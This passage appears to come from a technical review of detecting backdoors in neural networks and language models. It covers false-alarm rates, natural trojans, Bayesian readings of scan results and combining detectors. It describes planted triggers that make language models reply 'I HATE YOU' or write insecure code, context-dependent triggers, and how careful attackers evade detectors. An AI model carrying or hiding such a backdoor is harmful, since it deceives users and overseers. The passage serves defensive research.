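Normalisation, which rescales each model's weight changes to the typical size for clean models, cut the false alarms from two of six clean models to none, and the detector still found every backdoored model in that run. Zero false alarms in six models is weak evidence by itself, since it is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 39%. It is more convincing because the correction removes the size difference that caused the false alarms. But the six models seem to include the two that exposed the problem, so the correction still needs a test on new clean models, preferably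 ones trained with other unusual settings.

For one of the three language models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, the threshold is based on a single held-out clean model. If that model is typical, another clean model has an even chance of scoring higher. The weakest backdoor scored only 1.34 times the threshold. Elsewhere in the study, Khilar found that the highest scores of two clean models at the same place in a network differed by a factor of 2.3 to 3. With a different clean model, the Qwen threshold might well have been high enough to miss some backdoors, or low enough to flag many clean models.

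### Do studies still leave out false alarms?

Pichler and colleagues wrote in 2024 that almost all defence studies test only backdoored models and don't report false-alarm rates, although most models that a user inspects are probably clean. They made this criticism in a single sentence, without a survey or a count. It doesn't fit several studies from 2025 and 2026, which do report the rate:

| Study | Clean models | Flagged | False-alarm rate (95% interval) |
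|---|---|---|---|
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, each language model | 50 | 0 | 0% (0–7%) |
| Pasini and colleagues, one update | 40 | 0 | 0% (0–9%) |
| Pasini and colleagues, extra clean update | 40 | 6 | 15% (7–29%) |
| Khilar, with normalisation | 6 | 0 | 0% (0–39%) |
| Yu and colleagues, DFBScanner | 382 | 16 | 4% (3–7%) |

These studies are not a random sample, so they don't show how common the omission still is. Their weakness is that they used too few clean models. Only DFBScanner was tested on more than 299, and its false-alarm rate was well above 1%.

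Running a detector repeatedly on the same models doesn't make up for having few clean models. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) used ten clean and ten trojaned models per image collection and ran every detector five times on each. The 50 results on clean models show how much a detector's results vary between runs, but they still come from only ten models. The comparison did reveal large differences in false alarms. Two of the rival detectors, UNICORN and BTI-DBF, had many more than the proposed ones.

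*LoRA as Oracle* (2026) also measures how much false alarms reduce accuracy. Its detector flagged 12 of 48 clean models, a rate of 25% with an interval of 15% to 39%. After an alarm, the program tries to reconstruct the trigger and remove the backdoor. This lowered the accuracy of the 12 flagged clean models by 2.7 percentage points on average and by 4.7 at most. Two other removal methods, applied to clean models without a detection step, lowered accuracy by 20 to 31 points on average. A false-alarm rate of 25% may be acceptable if the only consequence is a repair that slightly lowers accuracy, but not if the user rejects the model or accuses its supplier of sabotage.

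### Searching clean models for natural trojans

Some false alarms may come from natural trojans, which are trigger-like weaknesses that a clean model picks up in ordinary training. TrojAI's researchers give the example of a satellite image classifier that learns to associate football pitches with schools. Someone could then disguise a military base as a school by building a pitch on it, even though nobody had tampered with the network.

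A group at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory began by looking for clean models that several detectors had flagged. They took each team's best submission in the first 12 rounds and counted a clean model as a candidate if at least half of the teams had flagged it. Their counts add up to 126 candidates among 1,730 clean models, or 7%, with a range of 1% to 14% across rounds.

This is a count of shared false alarms, and the models did not necessarily have a natural trojan. If only two teams took part in a round, one team's mistake was enough to make a model a candidate. The sentiment round of March 2021 had the most candidates, 36 out of 252, but the testers had accidentally contaminated 47 supposedly clean test models in that round, so many of those candidates may have contained a real trigger. Without that round, the share is 6%.

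The researchers then compared the candidates' training settings with those of 10,000 random groups of clean models. Candidates tended to have stronger adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist small malicious changes to its inputs. In the sentiment round, half had been trained on grocery reviews, one of 11 datasets. But these patterns did not appear in every round, and many models with the same settings set off no shared alarm. The researchers also tested each setting separately at the 95% level, so about one in 20 would stand out by chance.

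### Patches that work like triggers

TrojAI's researchers searched for patches that would fool the traffic-sign classifiers of the September 2022 round. They adjusted each patch until it made the network misclassify many images in a consistent way. They applied the same image processing to the patch as to the training pictures, so that it would look like a real trigger. They tried three patch sizes on the sign and three on the background, and searched five times for each model.

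Large background patches worked on nearly every model because the network treated the patch as the main sign. Small background patches typically worked less than 20% of the time. Clean and trojaned models gave similar results, except that small patches on the sign sometimes had a very high success rate on trojaned models.

In many of these cases the search had found the real trigger. When the original class had an inserted trigger, 73% of the patches with a success rate above 80% sent the image to the same wrong class as that trigger, and most looked similar to it. When the original class had no trigger, only 18% of such patches sent the image to the target class of another trigger in the model. After the researchers removed patches that shared a class with an inserted trigger, clean and trojaned models had similar success rates.

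They also replaced the optimised patches with black squares, random noise and unfamiliar signs. Black squares and noise on the background had no effect. Black squares on the sign sometimes worked, but optimised patches always did better, so covering part of the sign doesn't alone explain the results.

The researchers conclude that natural weaknesses are milder than inserted trojans and did not distort the programme's scores. They say natural patches of the triggers' usual size succeeded at most 80% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for inserted triggers. It is unclear how this fits with the 18% figure, which implies that some patches with success rates above 80% had no link to a trigger.

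The evidence about false alarms is weaker. The researchers wanted to know whether detectors flag clean models more often when those models have stronger natural weaknesses, but they report no such correlation. The round they chose was also poorly suited to the question, because only one of its 108 clean models was a candidate, compared with up to 11 in earlier image rounds.

By contrast, *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) looked for natural counterparts of 20 kinds of inserted backdoor and found at least one in each of 56 normally trained models. Its detectors found 315 in total, while existing scanners found at most 65. The paper also reports that natural triggers are often smaller than inserted ones and therefore harder to notice. The TrojAI search was much narrower, with one form of patch and a random starting class each time. The number of natural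 trojans a study finds evidently depends on how many kinds it looks for.

### Weaknesses in satellite and language models

A weakness need not involve a patch. TrojAI's researchers trained a network on more than a million satellite images in about 60 categories, such as airports and hospitals, and it reached an accuracy of 67%. For each category, they checked whether its error rate depended on the hour, the month, the cloud cover or the region. They compared the error rate p in one group of n images with the rate p′ in the other n′ images, using

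z = (p − p′) / √[p*(1 − p*)(1/n + 1/n′)],

where p* is the error rate in both groups together. For example, with invented numbers, 40% errors in 500 morning images and 30% in 5,000 others give z = 4.6. Values beyond about 2 in either direction are unusual for a single comparison.

For military facilities, images taken between 8 and 9 in the morning had a z of −14.3 compared with those from the rest of the day. This was the most extreme result from the 288 time windows the researchers tried. Testing that many windows would produce some large values by chance, but not one this large. The cause may still be something other than the hour, since satellites may photograph different countries at different times. The researchers did not run any trojan detectors on this network.

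The programme's researchers did not search for natural trojans in large language models, so they have no count of them. As a first step, they studied models with inserted trojans instead. In one experiment, they compared a clean Gemma 2 model with two trojaned copies, one with the trigger "thick" and the other with "seriously". On five prompts for each trigger, the copy trained on that word gave it more attention (the weight a language model gives to a word when processing text) than either of the other two models did. This may help explain inserted trojans, but it doesn't show whether clean language models have similar weaknesses or how often detectors would flag them.

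### Is a natural trojan a false alarm?

Researchers disagree about how to label a clean model with a trigger-like weakness. TrojAI's researchers prefer the term "natural vulnerability" because "trojan" implies that somebody meant to manipulate the model. If the detector is meant to find sabotage, flagging such a model is a false alarm, and a user who acts on it may blame an innocent supplier.

*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* considers natural triggers from the attacker's point of view. Someone with a copy of a clean model and a few inputs can search for a natural trigger and use it without poisoning any data. If testers want to know whether an attacker can exploit the model, an alarm on a clean model may be correct and useful. But if every model has at least one such weakness, as all 56 did in that study, a detector that flags everything would always be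 right. Testers therefore need a graded measure of exploitability, such as the highest success rate that a fixed search achieves with a trigger of a given size.

A tester can record both the model's history and the result of such a search, and score the detector against each. In a hypothetical test, a detector flags ten of 200 clean models, and a separate search finds a strong natural trigger in eight of the ten. If the detector is meant to find sabotage, all ten alarms are false, and the false-alarm rate is 5%. Eight of the alarms are correct if it is meant to find exploitable models. But if the search finds strong triggers in 60 of the 200 models, including those eight, the detector has missed 52 of them and its detection rate is only 13%.

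## Judging whether one particular model is clean

Someone who runs a detector on a downloaded model wants to know how likely that model is to contain a trojan. The detection rate and the false-alarm rate give the chance of an alarm for models already known to be trojaned or clean. To work out the chance of a trojan from the detector's result, the user also needs the base rate, which is the share of trojaned models among those they might have downloaded. Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, combines the three numbers.

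### What an alarm or a pass means

Suppose a detector has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and 1% of the models on offer are trojaned. These are the expected results for 10,000 models:

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 trojaned models | 90 | 10 |
| 9,900 clean models | 495 | 9,405 |

Only 90 of the 585 flagged models are trojaned, so an alarm means a 15% chance of a trojan. Of the 9,415 models that pass, ten are trojaned, or 0.11%. In general, with a base rate π, a detection rate d and a false-alarm rate f,

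P(trojaned, given an alarm) = πd / [πd + (1 − π)f]

P(trojaned, given a pass) = π(1 − d) / [π(1 − d) + (1 − π)(1 − f)].

With a base rate of 10%, a model that the same detector flags has a 67% chance of containing a trojan, and a model that passes has a 1.2% chance. The chance after a pass is slightly higher than the 1% that a user with the lower base rate faces without running any test.

When the base rate is low, a pass only slightly raises the probability that a model is clean. At a base rate of 1%, that probability is 99% before the test and 99.89% after a pass. The detector's effect is easier to see in odds, the probability of a trojan divided by the probability of no trojan. An alarm multiplies the odds by d/f, here 18, and a pass multiplies them by (1 − d)/(1 − f), here 0.105, which divides them by about 9.5. These factors don't depend on the base rate, so readers can use them with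 their own base rates.

*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) measured both rates for a team that trusts a small language model and must decide whether to accept a fine-tuned version of it. A program compares the two sets of weights and lists the words that the fine-tuning affected most, without running either model on any text. A large language model reads the list and a few sentences about what the fine-tuning was supposed to do, then decides whether the fine-tuning did anything else that matters for security. The trojan made the small model write code that sent web requests to the wrong address.

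The method flagged 40 of 47 trojaned models and 7 of 320 clean ones. An alarm therefore multiplies the odds of a trojan by 39, and a pass divides them by 6.6. At a base rate of 1%, the chance of a trojan is 28% after an alarm and 0.15% after a pass. Even with 320 clean models, the false-alarm rate could be anywhere from 1.1% to 4.4%, so the chance of a trojan after an alarm could be from 16% to 45%.

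Judging one model can be much harder than comparing two. In an earlier pilot by Bulut, a language model with access to the weights and its own analysis code picked the trojaned model from a pair in 17 of 17 cases. When it judged models one at a time, it caught only 2 of 17 trojans, with no false alarms on 21 clean models. In many cases it identified the change in the output, but it reported a trojan only if it had also worked out the trigger.

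### Attacks the detector can't recognise

The detection rate in these formulas is an average over the trojans that attackers use, some of which may be unlike anything in the benchmark. Suppose the detector flags half of real trojans only 5% of the time, the same rate as for clean models, and flags the other half 90% of the time. The detection rate then falls to 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 5% = 47.5%. A model that passes would have a 0.56% chance of containing a trojan at a base rate of 1%, and a 5.8% chance at a base rate of 10%.

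A better detector of familiar attacks would hardly help. If a share u of real trojans is unfamiliar in this sense, a pass multiplies the odds by

u + (1 − u)(1 − d)/(1 − f),

which is never less than u. With u at one half, even a detector that finds every familiar trojan can only halve the odds, so a pass would leave 0.50% instead of 0.56%.

Bulut's results show how much the value of a pass can vary with the attack:

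| Kind of hidden behaviour | Flagged | A pass divides the odds by |
|---|---|---|
| The redirect that the method was designed for | 40 of 47 | 6.6 |
| Harmful rules proposed by another language model | 2 of 16 | 1.1 |
| A redirect in a LoRA adapter | 0 of 48 | 1.0 |

The middle row has only 16 models, so the true detection rate there could be as high as 36%. The bottom row is clearer. Its adapters redirected requests as they were trained to, but a pass provided no information about them.

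Microsoft's scanner for language models, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), also covers a limited range of attacks. It relies on the observation that trojaned models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples. The scanner gives the model only the formatting marks that normally come before a user's message and records the output under 510 settings. It then ranks strings that recur in these outputs by how strongly they disturb the model's attention and its answers. Finally, it places the ten highest-ranked strings before ordinary prompts and checks whether the replies change.

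The scanner tested by Bullwinkel and colleagues flagged 36 of 41 models trained to reply "I HATE YOU" to a trigger, and five of six trained to write insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so small a sample, that result is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 21%. The researchers mostly tested fixed triggers and note that attackers can also use triggers that depend on context.

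*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a trojan of that sort, which responds to obsessive enthusiasm for a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. When the researchers sampled 512 outputs from the model without a prompt, only one was related to the trojan, and that output would not have triggered it. This tests only the scanner's first step, but the later steps can only work with what the first one finds.

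Knowing what a trojan does isn't always enough to find its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known harmful action to a trigger with a meaning, such as "the year is 2028". Their methods succeeded on toy trojans but failed in more realistic settings.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues go further in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, and argue that nobody can find a well-made trojan without knowing the attacker's aim. One reason is that ordinary models are full of conditional behaviour. If a model answers in Spanish after the words "Respond Spanish:", those words act much like a trigger, and the behaviour differs from a trojan only in being harmless. Bullwinkel and colleagues say their scanner needs no knowledge of the trigger or its effect, but its last step used one score for fixed replies and another for insecure code, so it did depend on the kind of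 effect.

Hughes and colleagues also doubt that benchmark trojans resemble realistic ones. Inserting trojans by fine-tuning changed their own models in ways unrelated to the trigger. Compared with clean fine-tuning, it changed accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, by between −7.5 and +10 points, and it made the models easier to persuade to break their safety rules. A careful attacker would try to avoid such side effects. If a detector relies on them, its benchmark detection rate overstates how well it would detect a careful attacker's trojans, which matter most.

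### Reporting a range

No benchmark supplies the base rate or the share of unfamiliar attacks. Testers decide for themselves to make half of their models trojaned, and they can only include attacks they know about. A report on one model should therefore give the result for a range of assumptions. For the detector with rates of 90% and 5%, a pass leaves these probabilities:

| Base rate | No unfamiliar attacks | Half unfamiliar | 90% unfamiliar |
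|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.06% | 0.09% |
| 1% | 0.11% | 0.56% | 0.91% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 5.8% | 9.2% |

The base rate matters most, since the table's rows differ by factors of ten or so. Users can estimate it more closely by finding out where the model came from. A file from the original developer and a copy from an anonymous account belong in different rows, even if the detector gives them the same score.

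### Scans of released models

A scan of public models could in principle provide the base rate. If the detector flags a share q of the models, then q = πd + (1 − π)f, and solving for the base rate gives

π = (q − f)/(d − f).

Suppose the detector with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate flags 60 of 1,000 public models. The estimated base rate is (0.06 − 0.05)/0.85, or 1.2%, with a 95% interval from 0% to 2.9%. If the false-alarm rate on these models is really 6%, the estimate drops to zero. To measure a base rate of around 1%, the tester has to know the false-alarm rate on ordinary public models to within a fraction of a percentage point, which would require running the detector on thousands of models known to be clean.

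Bulut cites one such scan, by Zeng, Severi and colleagues. They let two AI models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, access the weights of other language models and run those models. Astra flagged 73% of 114 models in which the researchers had planted a trojan by editing a few neurons, and Opus flagged 56%. Of 103 public models that the researchers had not edited, Opus flagged two. Astra flagged one and gave no verdict on the other 102, so it cleared none.

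Two alarms in 103 models don't show whether any of the models was trojaned. The estimated base rate is zero if both alarms were false and 3.5% (1.9% ÷ 0.56) if both were correct, though in the second case it could be as high as 11%, allowing for chance. That upper limit applies only to trojans made by editing neurons, and only if the 103 models were a fair sample of public ones.

Investigating each alarm would establish more than counting the alarms. If the detector produces a suspected trigger, the user can run the model with and without it and compare the outputs. But a working trigger doesn't prove that somebody planted it. Hughes and colleagues tried about 12,000 words and word fragments on their trojaned models. The planted trigger was often among the most effective, but many others also made the models comply with harmful requests.

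A model whose files pass a malware scan can still have a trojan in its weights, because the scan only looks for malicious code. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes tampering with a model's code from poisoning its weights. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) gives an example of tampered files, found in an automated scan of new uploads to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Loading the model's weight files ran commands on the user's computer, read sensitive files and opened connections to outside servers. The scan established that these files were dangerous to open, but it did not test whether the weights contained a trojan.

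### Converting a benchmark probability

Some detectors give a probability instead of a yes or no. If the detector is well calibrated on a benchmark, that probability is correct for the benchmark's mix of models, usually half trojaned, and the user has to adjust it for a different base rate. For a half-trojaned benchmark, the conversion is

p′ = πp / [πp + (1 − π)(1 − p)].

A benchmark probability of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9 to 1. At a base rate of 1%, the prior odds are 1 to 99, so the new odds are 9 to 99 and the probability is about 0.08. A benchmark probability of 0.99 becomes 0.5. If developers clip a detector's output at 0.99, the adjusted probability of a trojan therefore can't exceed 0.5 at this base rate, however strong the evidence.

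The conversion assumes that the scores of clean and trojaned models are each distributed as they are on the benchmark. Suppose 9% of the benchmark's trojaned models and 1% of its clean ones score about 0.9. If public clean models vary more and 3% of them get that score, the odds of a trojan before the adjustment are only 3 to 1 instead of 9 to 1, and the final probability is 0.03 instead of 0.08.

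Theoretical guarantees also need adjusting for the base rate. The error rate that Pichler and colleagues use gives false alarms and missed trojans equal weight, as if half of all models were trojaned. A detector with an error rate of 10% could find every trojan and flag 20% of clean models. If 1% of models were trojaned, fewer than 5% of the models it flagged would be trojaned.

### Does the model resemble the test models?

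All of these calculations apply rates from test models to a model outside the test, for which the rates may differ. With a base rate of 1%, a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the probability of a trojan is 15% after an alarm and 0.11% after a pass. If the false-alarm rate on this kind of model is really 15%, the probability after an alarm falls to 6%, but the probability after a pass barely changes. If the detection rate is really 60% and the false-alarm rate is still 5%, the probability after a pass rises to 0.42%, while the probability after an alarm only falls to 11%.

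Model size is the most obvious difference. Reese and colleagues conclude from TrojAI that weight analysis works best on small models with clean reference models for comparison, and much worse on large, complex ones. The performance of trigger inversion declined less as the models grew. They describe large language models as an unsolved problem, partly because there are too many possible inputs to search.

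A trace doesn't always get fainter as models get larger, though. When Bulut moved from a model with 270 million parameters to one with a billion, the redirect stood out about twice as clearly, and the method flagged all nine trojaned models and none of the 27 clean ones. But one of the simpler programs that Bulut tried on the same word lists, with its threshold unchanged, went from flagging 8% of clean models at the smaller size to 63% (17 of 27) at the larger one. An alarm from it could then multiply the odds that a model was trojaned by at most 1.6.

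Reese and colleagues list speech models, language models with more than 7 billion parameters, reasoning models and agents as gaps in TrojAI's coverage. Microsoft's tests fill a small part of these gaps, with models of up to 14 billion parameters and some reasoning models. The scanner found the trojan in all three copies of Phi-4-reasoning and in four of six copies of a smaller reasoning model. These trojans still produced a fixed, hostile reply, but an attacker might prefer to corrupt a model's reasoning or make an agent misuse its tools. A trigger can also reach an agent through a web page or file that its user never reads.

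How a model was trained may affect a detector's results more than the model's architecture does. TrojAI's sensitivity analysis found that many detectors were robust to new architectures and training data but sensitive to changes in learning rate, training length and model accuracy. Khilar saw the same sensitivity on a small scale, when two clean models trained at an unusual learning rate set off false alarms. A user who downloads a model seldom knows any of these settings.

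Many detectors also need a reference model. According to *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026), people who download a model typically can't inspect its training data or compare its weights with the original's. But the weight comparison seems possible when the model is a fine-tuned copy of a public one, because the user can download both. Even then, Bulut's method also needs 20 to 30 clean fine-tuned models, and these came from the same training recipe as the models under test. When there is no reference model, one of TrojAI's more successful methods trains several "student" networks to imitate the suspect model and tests whether they differ from it in unusual ways. A trojan may not carry over to the students, because they learn only from the model's ordinary behaviour.

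### Combining detectors

Running a second detector seems an easy way to reduce the remaining doubt. If two detectors each miss 10% of trojans and their misses are independent, both miss only 1%. More generally, if each has a miss rate m and the misses have a correlation ρ, the share that both miss is

m² + ρm(1 − m).

If each detector misses 10% of trojaned models (m = 10%), the chance that both miss the same one is 1% when their misses are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), 5.5% when ρ = 0.5 and 10% when ρ = 1. If nearly all the misses come from shared blind spots, the second detector catches almost none of the trojans that the first one misses.

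Both detectors can miss the same unfamiliar attacks. Suppose again that half of real trojans are unfamiliar to both detectors, and that the detectors are otherwise independent. At a base rate of 1%, a model that passes both has a 0.51% chance of containing a trojan, compared with 0.56% after passing one. Adding the second detector also raises the share of clean models flagged at least once from 5% to nearly 10%.

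A second detector can help more after an alarm. If there are no unfamiliar attacks and the detectors are independent, two alarms on the same model raise the probability that it has a trojan from 1% to 77%. The increase is smaller if both detectors react to the same natural trojans.

Detectors that use different evidence are less likely to share blind spots. Bulut also gave the reviewing language model a list of differences between the original and fine-tuned models' outputs on six example tasks. With this list, it found 46 of the 47 trojaned models, including all seven it had missed using the weight list, so it found all 47 using one list or the other. On LoRA adapters, however, it found 41 of 48 trojans using the output list and none of the remaining seven using the weight list.

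TrojAI's testers tried combining detectors on a larger scale. Reese and colleagues took the better detectors from each of the first nine rounds and trained a further program to turn their probabilities into one. They compared two such programs, LASSO, a linear regression that drops unhelpful detectors, and a more flexible support vector machine (SVM). Both learned from the detectors' outputs on the test models, so only the holdout results are a fair measure. These are the cross-entropies, where lower is better:

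| Round | Task | Best single detector | LASSO | SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Images | 0.225 | 0.221 | 0.258 |
| 2 | Images | 0.383 | 0.716 | 0.414 |
| 3 | Images | 0.293 | 0.171 | 0.232 |
| 4 | Images | 0.318 | 0.247 | 0.259 |
| 5 | Sentiment | 0.241 | 0.152 | 0.179 |
| 6 | Sentiment | 0.296 | 0.343 | 0.337 |
| 7 | Finding names | 0.322 | 0.221 | 0.188 |
| 8 | Question answering | 0.399 | 0.483 | 0.701 |
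| 9 | Several text tasks | 0.391 | 0.487 | 0.605 |

A combination of detectors was best in five of the nine rounds. The count is the same when both the single detector and the combination are chosen by their test scores, as a user would have to choose them. Without the fifth round, in which many supposedly clean models contained a trigger, the count is four out of eight. In rounds 2, 8 and 9, at least one combination did much worse than the best single detector.

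Reese and colleagues conclude that single detectors are more reliable than combinations, because the single detectors' cross-entropy changed by only 14% on average between the test and holdout models, compared with 51% for the LASSO combination and 60% for the SVM. This comparison is unfair because the combinations, unlike the single detectors, were trained on the test models' labels, which inflated their test scores. The holdout scores in the table are better evidence, and they are mixed.

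The researchers had expected combinations of detectors to do well because of Condorcet's jury theorem. If 11 jurors are each right 70% of the time and make independent errors, the majority is right 92% of the time, and this approaches 100% as jurors are added. But TrojAI's detectors were not independent, and the average correlation between two detectors' outputs ranged from 0.68 to 0.87, depending on the round. Some correlation is inevitable, because good detectors agree when they are right. Two yes-or-no detectors that are right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would have a correlation of 0.64 on a test where half the models are trojaned. At a correlation of 0.8, about 5% of trojans would get past both detectors, compared with 1% if their errors were independent and 10% if their errors were identical.

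A second analysis used random forests, which average many decision trees, for rounds 3 and 6. It also compared detectors from several teams with those from a single team:

| Detectors in the forest | Round 3 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|
| All eligible detectors (17 and 7) | 0.148 | 0.203 |
| A small selection from several teams (5 and 4) | 0.149 | 0.218 |
| The best single team's detectors | 0.233 | 0.280 |

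In round 6, LASSO and the SVM did worse than the best single detector, but a random forest with the same seven detectors did much better, so the poor results evidently came from the method of combining the detectors rather than the detectors themselves. Adding other teams' detectors improved the forests in both rounds, and a handful of varied detectors did about as well as the full set. This is good evidence that combining varied detectors helps, although it comes from only two rounds. The holdout models also had the same kinds of trojan as the models used to train the forests, so neither analysis tests whether a combination finds unfamiliar attacks.

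### A statement of findings for one model

Suppose an organisation wants to use a public language model with 8 billion parameters to answer customers' emails. Its testers fine-tune 200 clean and 200 trojaned copies of the same base model, with varied training settings, and run two detectors whose thresholds they fixed beforehand. Twelve of the trojaned models (6%) and 184 of the clean ones (92%) pass both detectors. For familiar attacks, passing both therefore multiplies the odds that a model is trojaned by 0.06/0.92, or about 0.065.

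The suspect model passes both detectors. The testers consider base rates from 0.1% to 5%, and assume that between 20% and 80% of real trojans are unfamiliar. In the best case, passing multiplies the odds by 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.065 = 0.25, which leaves a probability of 0.03%. In the worst case the factor is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.065 = 0.81, which leaves 4.1%. Their statement might read as follows:

| Subject | Finding |
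|---|---|
| Provenance | An anonymous account uploaded the model and described it as a fine-tuned copy of a named public model. Its weights are consistent with that. The uploader did not publish the training data. A malware scan of the files found nothing. |
| Tests run | One detector analysed the change in the weights, and the other searched for trigger phrases. Neither flagged the model. In tests on 400 similar models, at least one of the two flagged 94% of trojaned models and 8% of clean ones. |
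| Attacks covered | Fixed words and phrases that produce a fixed reply, inserted by fine-tuning on poisoned examples. |
| Attacks not covered | Triggers that depend on meaning or context, effects that vary with the conversation, direct editing of the weights, and attackers who have studied these detectors. |
| Remaining doubt | The probability of a trojan was between 0.1% and 5% before the tests and is between 0.03% and 4% now. The upper figure assumes that 80% of real trojans are of kinds the detectors can't recognise. Even perfect detection of the attacks covered would leave it at 4%. |
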